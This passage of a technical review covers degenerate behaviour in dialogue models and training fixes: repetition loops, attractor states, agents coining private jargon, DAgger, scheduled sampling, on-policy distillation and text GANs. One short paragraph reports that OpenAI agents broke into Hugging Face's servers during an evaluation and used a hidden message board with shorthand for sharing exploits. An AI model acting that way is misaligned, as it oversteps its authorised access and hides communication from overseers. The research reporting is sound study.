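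The figures of 65% and zero come from the text that Moshi produces along with its speech. When the researchers transcribed the audio with two speech-recognition models and applied the same test, all 40 unmodified conversations counted as repetitive. After the repair, the count was 2 with one model and 8 with the other. The improvement is large by either measure, but some audible repetition probably remains.

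PersonaPlex still went silent in almost half of the replays. In 94.7% of those cases, it began speaking again within a minute after the two minutes of silence that the test requires. In live sessions, no type of failure affected more than 10% of conversations with either repaired model. Gemini's ratings of their coherence and relevance stayed steady, while the ratings for the unmodified models had dropped to the minimum within about ten minutes.

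An older method, which keeps the first four entries and renumbers the whole cache at every step, also prevented gibberish. But it took 1.03 seconds to process each second of sound, too slow for live conversation. Keeping one entry and adding the penalty took 0.75 seconds. This repair doesn't lengthen the models' memory, so they still can't access anything from more than four minutes ago except that first entry.

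None of these experiments varied how much human conversation the models had trained on, so they can't show how much of the collapse comes from imitating people. It isn't public whether Moshi's original training, or PersonaPlex's, used the same chunks as the fine-tuning code. A model trained only on human conversation should have the same problem if all its training examples began with an empty cache. The repair worked without changing what the models had learned from people.

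### When both speakers are models

A person usually brings something new to a conversation. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues removed the person and had two language models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, converse with each other. They started each of 50 conversations with a sentence from a source such as a novel, a news article or Wikipedia, and each model then wrote 25 messages of at most 50 tokens.

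The researchers read the 50 conversations and judged that 35 fell into loops. One opened with a remark about train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. It ended in a list of places that began "I like to go to the local grocery store" and continued with the pharmacy, the post office and the library. Once one model produced a repetitive message, the other usually continued the pattern. The conversations that didn't loop sometimes changed subject abruptly or switched to computer code.

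A constant 2.4% risk of entering a loop at each message would produce about 35 loops in 50 conversations. At that rate, only about 9% of conversations would reach 100 messages without entering one. The actual starting points varied widely, so this is only a rough guide.

Both were base models, so the loops can't be a side effect of rewards or instruction training. Greedy decoding didn't cause them either, because the researchers sampled at random, with a temperature of 0.7 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95. But the set-up made loops unusually likely. Each model received only the other's latest message, with no instructions and no record of the earlier conversation, even when it had already written the same thing five times. The models had also been trained to imitate general text rather than dialogue specifically, and nothing in the input indicated that they were in a conversation.

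Assistants given a role and a topic tend to settle into habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) investigated whether each of seven language models had its own attractor, a state that a system tends to end up in from many starting points. The models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. Their parameters stayed fixed throughout.

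Researchers converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When models debated their own copies, their average paths began close together and moved apart over the turns. The paths also separated when the researchers replaced the supporter and opponent roles with neutral ones. When they repeated some debates with different random draws, the paths reached similar regions again.

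To check that the end points of different models were distinct, Ko and Geiping calculated a separation score. For model $A$, it is the average squared distance $d^2$ from its end points to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread $W$ of its own. They take a score above 1 as evidence of separation, and all eight models in their table score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score can be rewritten as

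$$\frac{d^2(A,B)}{W(A)} = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two groups. Nothing on the right can be negative, so the score can't fall below 1, even for two models that behave identically. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The separate paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that models have characteristic tendencies. The regions in which their debates end may still overlap a good deal.

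In conversations between different models, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little, but other models' style became more like its own, including its tendency to comment on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

In the most extreme case that Ko and Geiping describe, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of these conversations drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. They moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received, and the effect compounds. This would resemble the feedback that causes repetition, except that it amplifies tone instead of words.

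### Agents that develop jargon

In September 2026, two groups reported that AI agents working together had begun to use language that outsiders found hard to follow. The better-controlled study is *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), which the research funder Schmidt Sciences supported. In its task, two agents have to save a sick alien called a Veyru. One agent can see the symptoms and act on them, while the other has the list of treatments. The list changes every round, so memorising it doesn't help, and every character the agents send uses up a second of the patient's time.

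The researchers used an alien because, in a human medical setting, the models relied on their existing medical knowledge. They ran the game 120 times with three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each run had 15 rounds, with a limit of either 2,000 or 150 characters per round. In half the runs, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds without any limit.

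The agents wrote English when they had plenty of characters and no discussion, but with a tight character limit and a discussion, they agreed on abbreviations and built up a code. The average perplexity of their messages under GPT-2 rose from 320 to 1,700. Perplexity alone doesn't show that a message is unreadable, and the messages were already unlike ordinary prose at 320. The agents could also write and understand combinations that hadn't occurred in the game before, which is better evidence of a working code.

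The code was in the agents' context, not in their parameters, so the drift occurred within a conversation, and a pair of agents with no record of earlier rounds would have to start again from English. When the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that could read earlier rounds but not the discussions, the newcomer learned the code by seeing it used. Weaker models that had failed to develop their own code could also learn one this way.

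Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) mentions a case outside the laboratory. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had set up a hidden message board and developed shorthand for sharing exploits.

In the other study, Emergence, a New York company, placed groups of ten agents in eight simulated worlds for up to 16 days. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, agents in one world used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times to warn that nobody's actions would be forgotten. In the GPT-5.5 world, "clean null" came to mean that someone had checked for a signal and confirmed there was none.

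Nobody limited message length here. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that Emergence neither told the agents to invent expressions nor rewarded them for it. The agents behaved much like the groups of people Baronchelli has studied, in which one member introduces a term and the others adopt it.

The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on Emergence's full report, puts the share of incomprehensible messages at 40% in the Gemini world, 35% in OpenAI's and 30% in Claude's. La Nación gives higher figures of about 55%, 50% and over 40%, which appear to be peaks. It also reports that the Qwen and Mistral worlds almost always stayed below 5%.

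Other language models made these judgements, following instructions to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning of a message. The figures are therefore estimates of how many messages would puzzle an outsider, and it is hard to know how unusual they are without a comparable score for the chat of a close-knit human team. According to The Insider, Emergence itself cautions that shared jargon isn't evidence of deliberate concealment, the motive implied by the headline of Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026).

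Unlike the two base models that fell into loops, the models in the debates, the Veyru game and Emergence's worlds had been trained further after learning to predict text. Their habits could come from human writing, that later training or the situation, and these studies don't separate the three. There is some evidence that later training matters. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse rare word sequences and nouns turned into verbs, compared with paraphrases. In a separate experiment, tuning a model with a penalty on length moved its language further from people's.

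## Correcting the agent in conversations it produces itself

Changing the decoding rule or the cache can stop an agent from looping, but it doesn't teach the agent what to write after a mistake. Adding more human transcripts may not teach it either, because the agent needs examples of how to continue after an error like "i want the the", and transcripts of competent negotiators rarely contain them.

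*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed the problem with a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps on a track floating in space, and a program learned to steer by copying the person's joystick movements. Training on more laps didn't reduce how often the program fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its imitator often got stuck against obstacles, a position in which it had never seen the expert.

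More data can still make the first mistake rarer, as Foster and colleagues proved for models that can reproduce the expert exactly. The kart program steered by a weighted sum of pixel colours, so it probably couldn't have copied a human driver exactly, however many laps it trained on. Human conversations also contain some repairs, such as "sorry, i meant the hats", but these correct human mistakes, not an agent's.

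### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner make its mistakes and then asks the expert about them:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and return to step 2.

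With about 1,000 steering decisions per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

DAgger also has a better guarantee than plain imitation. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in situations it reaches itself. Suppose also that if the expert took over right after a wrong step, that step would add at most $u$ to the total cost. Over $T$ steps, the learner's cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

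$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

For plain imitation the limit is $T^2\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ measured in the situations the expert encounters. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and $u = 3$, the limit is 0.3 for DAgger and 10 for plain imitation. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its learner has to handle more kinds of situation and may have a higher error rate. If a mistake is irreversible, like agreeing to a bad deal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

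Correcting the agent takes a person much longer in dialogue than in kart racing. Twenty rounds of kart racing took about 20,000 steering decisions, which at five a second is little more than an hour of a person's time. In the bargaining game, an agent writes about 25 words per dialogue. Supplying the next word at every point in 1,000 dialogues, in each of 20 rounds, would take a person almost 700 hours at five seconds a word. Having the person rewrite whole messages would cut the number of answers from 500,000 to about 66,000, but it wouldn't show the agent how to continue a message that has already gone wrong. Each human answer is also only one of many good ones, so the agent needs a lot of answers to learn how people vary.

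Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a program that read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. DAgger needed no new labels for this task, because the correct letter is the one on the page, whatever the program guessed before it. The program's accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when training used the program's own guesses.

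### Reusing the transcript as the expert

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) applies the same shortcut to text. At each position, the training program puts the human word into the context with probability $\eta$, and otherwise puts in a word sampled from the model. Either way, the loss is the usual log loss on the next word of the human transcript. Training starts with $\eta = 1$, which is ordinary imitation training, and gradually lowers $\eta$ until most of the words in the context come from the model. The method helped win the 2015 MSCOCO image captioning competition.

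In a transcript, unlike on a handwritten page, the right next word depends on the previous one. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) works out the consequences for two-word texts. Suppose people write "one ball" half the time and "two hats" the other half. The model learns to begin with "one" or "two" equally often. If the program then replaces "one" in the transcript "one ball" with the model's sample, "two", the loss still rewards the model for predicting "ball". The model therefore learns to write "two ball", which people never write.

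With $P$ for the human distribution and $\pi$ for the model's, the quantity that scheduled sampling reduces is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \| \pi_1) \;+\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{2|z} \| \pi_{2|z})\right] \;+\; (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_1}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2 \| \pi_{2|z})\right]$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the first and second words, and $z$ is the first word in the context. The middle term compares the model with what people write after $z$. The target in the last term is $P_2$, the overall frequency of second words. Because $P_2$ does not depend on $z$, this term pulls the model towards ignoring its first word.

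| Chance of keeping the human word | Best probability of "ball" after "one" | Share of output that no person would write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

This training would worsen a model that already wrote exactly as people do, and more transcripts wouldn't help. Huszár argues that in the extreme case, the best network just counts its position in the text and ignores the words. Such a model would recover easily from a mistake, but only because the mistake doesn't affect what it writes next.

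Huszár speculates that the method did so well in a competition because training stopped before it reached the bad optimum, and that some of the improvement was luck. Neglecting earlier words may also do less harm in the competition's captioning task than in negotiation, because the picture supplies much of a caption's content, while a negotiator has no picture to use.

DAgger avoids the problem by asking for a new answer. Shown "two", a person would continue with "hats".

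### A teacher model in place of the person

On-policy distillation gets those new answers cheaply from a stronger language model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the older form, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, which leaves the same exposure bias as learning from human text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach. In the on-policy form, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token, like a chess program grading each of the novice's own moves.

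If $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $s_t$ the context before token $t$, a common version of the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The student generates the contexts. The divergence inside the sum is reverse KL, which weights each token by the probability the student assigns it. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, uses the teacher's probability as the weight instead. Imitation training reduces forward KL, with people as the teacher.

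The choice between them matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose that after "i want the", the teacher gives "ball" and "hats" 49.5% each and a second "the" 1%. A small student might be able to settle only on one of two compromises:

| | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|
| "ball" / "hats" / "the" | 35% / 35% / 30% | 97% / 2% / 1% |
| Forward KL | 0.31 | 1.26 |
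| Reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, which covers both good answers but stammers 30% of the time. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, which rarely stammers but also rarely asks for the hats. Huszár argued in 2015 that reverse KL is closer to what people want from generated text, since readers judge the text a model writes and don't see what it leaves out. Transcripts alone aren't enough to calculate reverse KL, because nobody knows how likely a person would be to write a sentence that no one has written, but a teacher model can assign a probability to any text.

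To illustrate the effect, the program takes one training step on the broad student, with a step size of 1, much larger than a real system would use. Each token's score is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's, and the average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.78. The program subtracts this average from each token's score, multiplies the difference by the student's probability for that token, and adds the result to the token's logit.

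| | "ball" | "hats" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.35 | −3.40 |
| Change in logit | +0.39 | +0.39 | −0.79 |
| Student after | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The reverse KL falls from 0.78 to 0.18. If the student writes "the the", the teacher also scores whatever comes next, so the student practices recovering from the repetition.

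The method scores every token, so it takes less compute than training on a single reward for the whole reply. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the method used for the Qwen3 models with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needs. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as signs of a wider shift towards training models on their own text.

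### When the student's conversation strays

The method assumes that the teacher gives good advice about any text the student produces. Several 2026 studies questioned this assumption for agents that act over many turns. In their experiments, the agent interacts with software, such as a text game or a search engine, rather than with a person.

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the teacher predicted the student's words. The teacher's perplexity rose from turn to turn and was still high after 200 training steps. The paper concludes that small errors lead the conversation into situations where the teacher's supervision is unreliable. Rising perplexity is weak evidence for this, because a reliable teacher would also give the student's mistakes a low probability.

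Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more directly on mathematical reasoning in *Backtracking When It Strays*. A teacher monitored a student's solution step by step. When a step became too improbable, the program returned to the last sound step and the teacher continued from there. The student then trained on examples that contained its faulty steps, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's correction.

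| Share of problems solved | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34.2% | 31.7% | 85.6% |
| Teacher continues from the faulty step | 30.8% | 27.9% | 82.8% |
| Faulty steps removed from the training example | 32.1% | 29.6% | 83.6% |

The teacher's help was less useful when it had to build on the student's error, and the student learned more when it could see its error being corrected. Both differences are small, but they are in the same direction on all three tests. On AIME 2024, where each model attempted 30 problems eight times, they amount to eight and five attempts out of 240.

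The multi-turn studies try different ways to keep the teacher's feedback useful. Li, Zheng and colleagues have the teacher write every turn at first, then reduce its share to zero over the first 80% of training. The student learns from the teacher's turns by forward KL, to learn everything the teacher demonstrates, and from its own turns by reverse KL, to stop writing what the teacher wouldn't. *TCOD* (2026) instead limits the student to short conversations at first and then lengthens them.

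*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the student's conversations as they are and changes how much each turn counts. The teacher takes in a turn and the software's response, then classifies the turn as needing no correction, a weak one or a strong one. The method also gives less weight to turns where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. Failed or malformed actions, which became more common later in the conversation, always count as needing a strong correction.

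*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from the student's own conversations. Its method replays conversations that the teacher has already had, stops at some turn, and lets the student write only that turn. Each turn is 0.6 times as likely to be chosen as the stopping point as the one before it.

The table compares these methods with plain on-policy distillation. The tests differ between rows, so only the last two columns within a row can be compared.

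| Study | Test | Plain method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | Household, science and shopping tasks, 1.7-billion-parameter student | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Household tasks in new rooms, 8-billion-parameter teacher | 61.9% | 70.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same, 32-billion-parameter teacher | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | Mathematics with a Python tool, 8-billion-parameter teacher | 51.0% | 53.7% |
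| Liao and colleagues | Questions answered by searching, 8-billion-parameter teacher | 39.1% | 39.0% |

Most of the changes helped, but not reliably. Part of Zhou and colleagues' 8-point gain may come from extra computation, since their method queries the teacher twice. Plain distillation with a doubled budget reached 64.9%. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' tests, *TCOD* reached 17.5%, between the plain method and their own. The teacher completed only 27.7% of the tasks.

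Their most informative result is that keeping the teacher throughout training did not raise the student's success rate above that of the plain method. The rate was 16.1% when the teacher wrote a fixed quarter of the turns, 15.6% when it wrote half and 14.8% when it wrote three quarters. Meanwhile, the average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 34.4 to 35.9. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a student with constant help learns to reproduce the teacher's intermediate steps but never learns to recover on its own.

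Liao and colleagues' results sit awkwardly with that explanation, because their student never has to live with its own earlier turns, and it still did as well as the plain method or better. They describe the choice as a trade-off. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of conversations the student would reach by turn $t$, and $\rho_t$ the distribution used in training. The gap between the training objective and an ideal one is then at most

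$$\sum_t \left( 2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[\text{teacher's error}] \right)$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Training on the student's own conversations makes the first term zero. Training on the teacher's tends to shrink the second.

They expected replay to help most when the teacher was far ahead of the student, but the figures don't clearly support this. For a student with 4 billion parameters, replay raised mathematics scores by 2.1 points with a teacher of the same size, 2.7 with one twice as large, and 1.4 with the largest and strongest teacher. Replay's practical advantage is more certain, since it needs no live software during training and each training conversation took at most a quarter of the time.

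### Copying a model instead of people

DAgger requires people to correct the agent's own conversations, which is expensive. On-policy distillation avoids this expense by training the agent to imitate a teacher model instead of people. The best possible student therefore writes exactly like the teacher, including wherever the teacher differs from people.

Suppose people ask for the ball 50% of the time, the hats 30% and the books 20%, while the teacher asks for them 90%, 8% and 2% of the time. By Sullivan and Koller's definition, an imitator that asks for them 45%, 30% and 25% of the time has a drift of 0.008, and the teacher has a drift of 0.56. Distillation would pull the imitator towards the teacher, though every message would still be good English. Under reverse KL, a student that couldn't match the teacher exactly might make requests even less varied than the teacher's.

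Real teacher models can also write very unlike humans. In Naous and colleagues' tests, a detector easily recognised GPT-4o when it played the user, and it would recognise a perfect student of GPT-4o just as easily. The multi-turn studies judge students by whether they complete tasks and answer correctly, so their results wouldn't show whether a student had become less human-like.

A teacher also has to suit its student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the method works only if the two have compatible patterns of reasoning and the teacher has capabilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. A larger model doesn't necessarily meet these conditions. Teachers from the same family with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were indistinguishable to the student. Wang, Yan and colleagues add that the two models need matching vocabularies.

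If a developer wants the agent to talk like a person, the teacher could be a larger model trained only on human conversation. But such a model is also prone to loops, so it might give a loop a good score even though a person in the same conversation would change the subject.

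## Training against a discriminator

A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell an agent's replies from human ones. It needs only human transcripts and the agent's replies, so it can evaluate the agent's own text without a person or a teacher model. In adversarial imitation, the agent is the generator, and it trains to write replies that the discriminator classifies as human. The discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest replies, so the test gets harder as the generator improves. Such pairs, called generative adversarial networks (GANs), date from 2014 and first succeeded with images.

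### Why it looked like a cure for exposure bias

A GAN's generator trains on its own replies, which removes the mismatch behind exposure bias. As Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues recount in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), researchers suspected that exposure bias was the root cause of poor machine-written text and proposed many GANs as a remedy.

A perfect discriminator would also supply a number that nobody can calculate from transcripts alone. Rearranging the ideal classifier's probability that a reply is human, $D = P/(P+\pi)$, gives

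$$\ln\frac{D(r)}{1-D(r)} = \ln P(r \mid c) - \ln \pi(r \mid c)$$

If people give a reply 6% of the time and the generator gives it 2% of the time, a perfect discriminator's output $D$ is 0.75, and the score $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. On-policy distillation uses the same score with a teacher model's probability in place of the human one. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) shows that rewarding the generator with this score reduces the reverse KL divergence from human text. But reducing reverse KL can narrow the range of replies, as it does in distillation, and a real discriminator only approximates the perfect one.

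### Why words require a policy gradient

An image generator can be trained by differentiating the discriminator's score with respect to the generator's parameters. A tiny change in the parameters makes some pixels slightly brighter, which changes the score slightly, so the training program can calculate which direction raises it. This doesn't work for text because words are discrete. If the probability of "ball" rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the program still draws either "ball" or another word, with nothing in between. Such a small change leaves almost every draw and its score the same, so the derivative of the score is zero.

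The average score over many draws does change smoothly, because it depends on the probabilities. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \ln \pi$, and with the discriminator held fixed, its gradient is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi}[D(r)] = \sum_r D(r)\,\nabla \pi(r) = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi}\left[D(r)\,\nabla \ln \pi(r)\right]$$

The last expression is a policy gradient, which the program can estimate by drawing replies and scoring them. The program usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the generator's expected score, from each score. This leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes each estimate less noisy.

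Suppose the generator gives "ball" a probability of 0.5, "hats" 0.3 and "books" 0.2. It draws "hats", which scores 0.6 against a baseline of 0.4. With a step size of 1, the update raises the probability of "hats" from 0.30 to 0.35. If "hats" had scored 0.2, its probability would have fallen to about 0.26, and the other two words would have gained whether or not they were any better, because the update uses only the score of the word drawn.

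### A chatbot trained to pass as human

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), Li and colleagues applied this method to chatbots trained on film subtitles:

1. Train the generator by imitation to predict each reply from the two utterances before it.
2. Train the discriminator on human replies and machine replies. Half of the machine replies come from random sampling and half from a search for good candidates.
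3. Take a human exchange, have the generator write its own reply to the same context, and update the discriminator on both replies. Do this five times.
4. Have the generator write another reply, score it with the discriminator, update the generator once, and return to step 3.

The reward is the discriminator's probability that the reply is human. For a reply $r$ with tokens $w_t$ in context $c$, the generator's update follows

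$$\left[D(c, r) - b(c)\right]\; \nabla \sum_t \ln \pi(w_t \mid c, w_{<t})$$

where a separate network estimates the baseline $b(c)$.

This rule gives every token in a reply the same reward or penalty. If the chatbot answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", the update penalises "I" as much as "don't", even though "I" could also begin a good answer, such as "I am John". Li and colleagues therefore also tried scoring each partial reply by completing it at random five times and averaging the discriminator's scores. A 20-token reply needs 100 completions, and a batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one GPU, so they spread the work over eight.

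A faster version trained the discriminator to score partial replies directly, using one randomly chosen fragment of each reply to limit overfitting. The scores were less accurate, and the random completions gave better results when time allowed.

### When the discriminator rejects everything

At first, the generator received no human replies after its initial imitation training. Its perplexity on human text rose sharply within a few hours with either kind of reward.

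Li and colleagues explain the breakdown as a loss of information. The generator happens to get worse for a few batches, the discriminator learns to recognise its replies almost perfectly, and every reply then gets a very low score. The table shows the effect with invented numbers.

| | Scores of four replies | Baseline | Weight of each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training works | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.15 | +0.15, −0.05, −0.10, 0 |
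| Discriminator rejects everything | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the generator learns to write more replies like the first one and fewer like the third. In the second row, all four replies are bad, and the scores don't indicate what a better reply would be. A generator that writes a good reply once in a million tries needs about a million samples to find one.

The generator's perplexity kept rising, which would not happen if its updates were exactly zero. One likely reason is that the baseline is only an estimate. If it is still 0.05 when every reply scores 0.01, each update lowers the probability of the reply the generator has just written. These changes would cancel out over enough sampled replies, but each update uses only one, so the generator drifts at random. Nothing in the reward would bring it back towards human text.

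Li and colleagues addressed this by showing the generator human replies again. Giving each human reply a reward of 1 is the same as an ordinary imitation update, so their program alternates imitation updates with updates based on the discriminator's score. An imitation update raises the probability of the human reply even if the generator would almost never have written it, so it still works when every sampled reply is bad. They also proposed a variant that weights each human reply by the discriminator's score and skips any reply that scores below the baseline.

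The adversarially trained chatbot gave more direct answers. When asked "how long have you had this falling sickness?", the chatbot trained only to imitate answered "i'm not a doctor", while the adversarially trained one answered "A few months, I guess." The table shows how often each method's replies fooled a separately trained classifier, and how well a second classifier could tell them from randomly chosen human remarks.

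| Method | Fooled the classifier | Told apart from random remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, likeliest token | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Imitation, with a penalty on replies that are likely in any context | 9.0% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, one reward per token | 9.8% | 95.2% |
| Imitation, random sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |

Adversarial training doubled the greedy imitator's fooling rate without making its replies less relevant. But the gain was only five percentage points, and the researchers had expected the test to favour adversarial training because the test resembles the training reward. Changing only the imitator's decoding rule raised the fooling rate nearly as much, though it made the replies less relevant.

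Human judges gave a stronger result. Groups of three judges compared 200 pairs of replies and preferred the adversarial chatbot in 62% of them and the baseline in 18%. When each chatbot held three-turn conversations with a copy of itself, judges preferred the adversarial chatbot's conversations in 72% of comparisons and the baseline's in 10%. The baseline was trained by imitation but used a mutual-information rule to choose among candidate replies, so these figures don't show how far adversarial training improves on imitation with greedy decoding. The comparisons also don't measure any loss of variety.

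The same training brought no clear benefit in preliminary tests on translation. Li and colleagues suggest that it helps more when there are many acceptable outputs, as in conversation.

### Losing one of two good replies

A generator can score well with a discriminator and still lose much of the variety in human replies. This is called mode collapse. Suppose people answer a question with "take the ball" half the time and "take the hats" the other half. The table shows a perfect discriminator's scores for three generators.

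| Generator's share, ball / hats | Score of "take the ball" | Score of "take the hats" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 0% / 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The first generator writes "take the ball" and "take the hats" as often as people do, so both replies get the same reward. The second writes "take the ball" too often, so "take the hats" gets a higher reward. A small shift towards "take the hats" would correct the imbalance, but while the discriminator stays fixed, the generator gets the most reward by always writing "take the hats".

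Once the discriminator adjusts to the generator's new output, it would score "take the ball" 1.00, but the generator no longer produces that reply and so never gets the reward. If the generator still produced it 1% of the time, the high score could make it overcorrect and produce the reply too often. Small updates to both models can settle near an even split between the two replies, while large updates can make the generator swing between them or stop producing one permanently.

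The discriminator in the example is perfect for the generator it was last trained against, but a real classifier might have a quirk that makes it always score one reply at 0.51 and the other at 0.49, even if both are good English. That difference would be enough to favour the first reply indefinitely.

Caccia and colleagues found that most published programs for text GANs were prone to extreme mode collapse, which made the reported results hard to reproduce. In their own tests, the entropy of the generator's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

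### Imitation at a lower temperature

A generator can look better because its output is less varied. Many early text GANs were compared on a synthetic task in which a network with random parameters produces the source text in place of human writers. The network's probabilities are known, so a tester can calculate exactly how likely it would be to produce any given text. The score is a log loss, which is lower when the network is more likely to produce the text. Caccia and colleagues compared the published scores with those of an imitator whose sampling temperature they lowered.

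| Model | Log loss under the source network |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Imitation, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Imitation, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Imitation, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

All four adversarial models beat the imitator at a temperature of 1. At 0.4, the same imitator beats all of them without further training. It scores best at 0.001, where it writes one sequence over and over, so the test rewards a complete loss of variety.

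Caccia and colleagues propose comparing models with a temperature sweep. The tester samples from each model at many temperatures and measures quality and variety at each one, which gives each model a curve instead of a single point. A model is better if it has higher quality at the same level of variety.

To give GANs a fair chance, they built one with options from several earlier papers, including imitation pretraining, separate rewards for each step, and alternating adversarial and imitation updates. They tried 300 combinations of settings for the GAN and 50 for the imitator. The imitator still scored better at every level of variety. The best GANs had long pretraining and the smallest learning rate, so adversarial training had changed them least.

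Their results on news sentences show why evaluating models at a single temperature can mislead. Quality here means overlap with real news, and the second column gives Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied text.

| | Overlap with real news | Overlap with its own sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Imitation, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

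The imitator beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN is more varied than the imitator but much worse in quality, so this row alone isn't enough to rank the two. In the sweep, the imitator matched SeqGAN's variety at higher temperatures with better quality, which ranks it above SeqGAN.

Overlap is a weak measure of quality, since an imitator tuned to match the score of real news wrote about "the decades and Senate of our assets". But measures based on separate language models also put imitation ahead. Poor tuning of the adversarial models probably doesn't explain the gap either, since the news scores for SeqGAN and LeakGAN came from a comparison by their own authors. Two independent follow-ups in 2019, which also covered film reviews and Wikipedia articles, found the same ranking.

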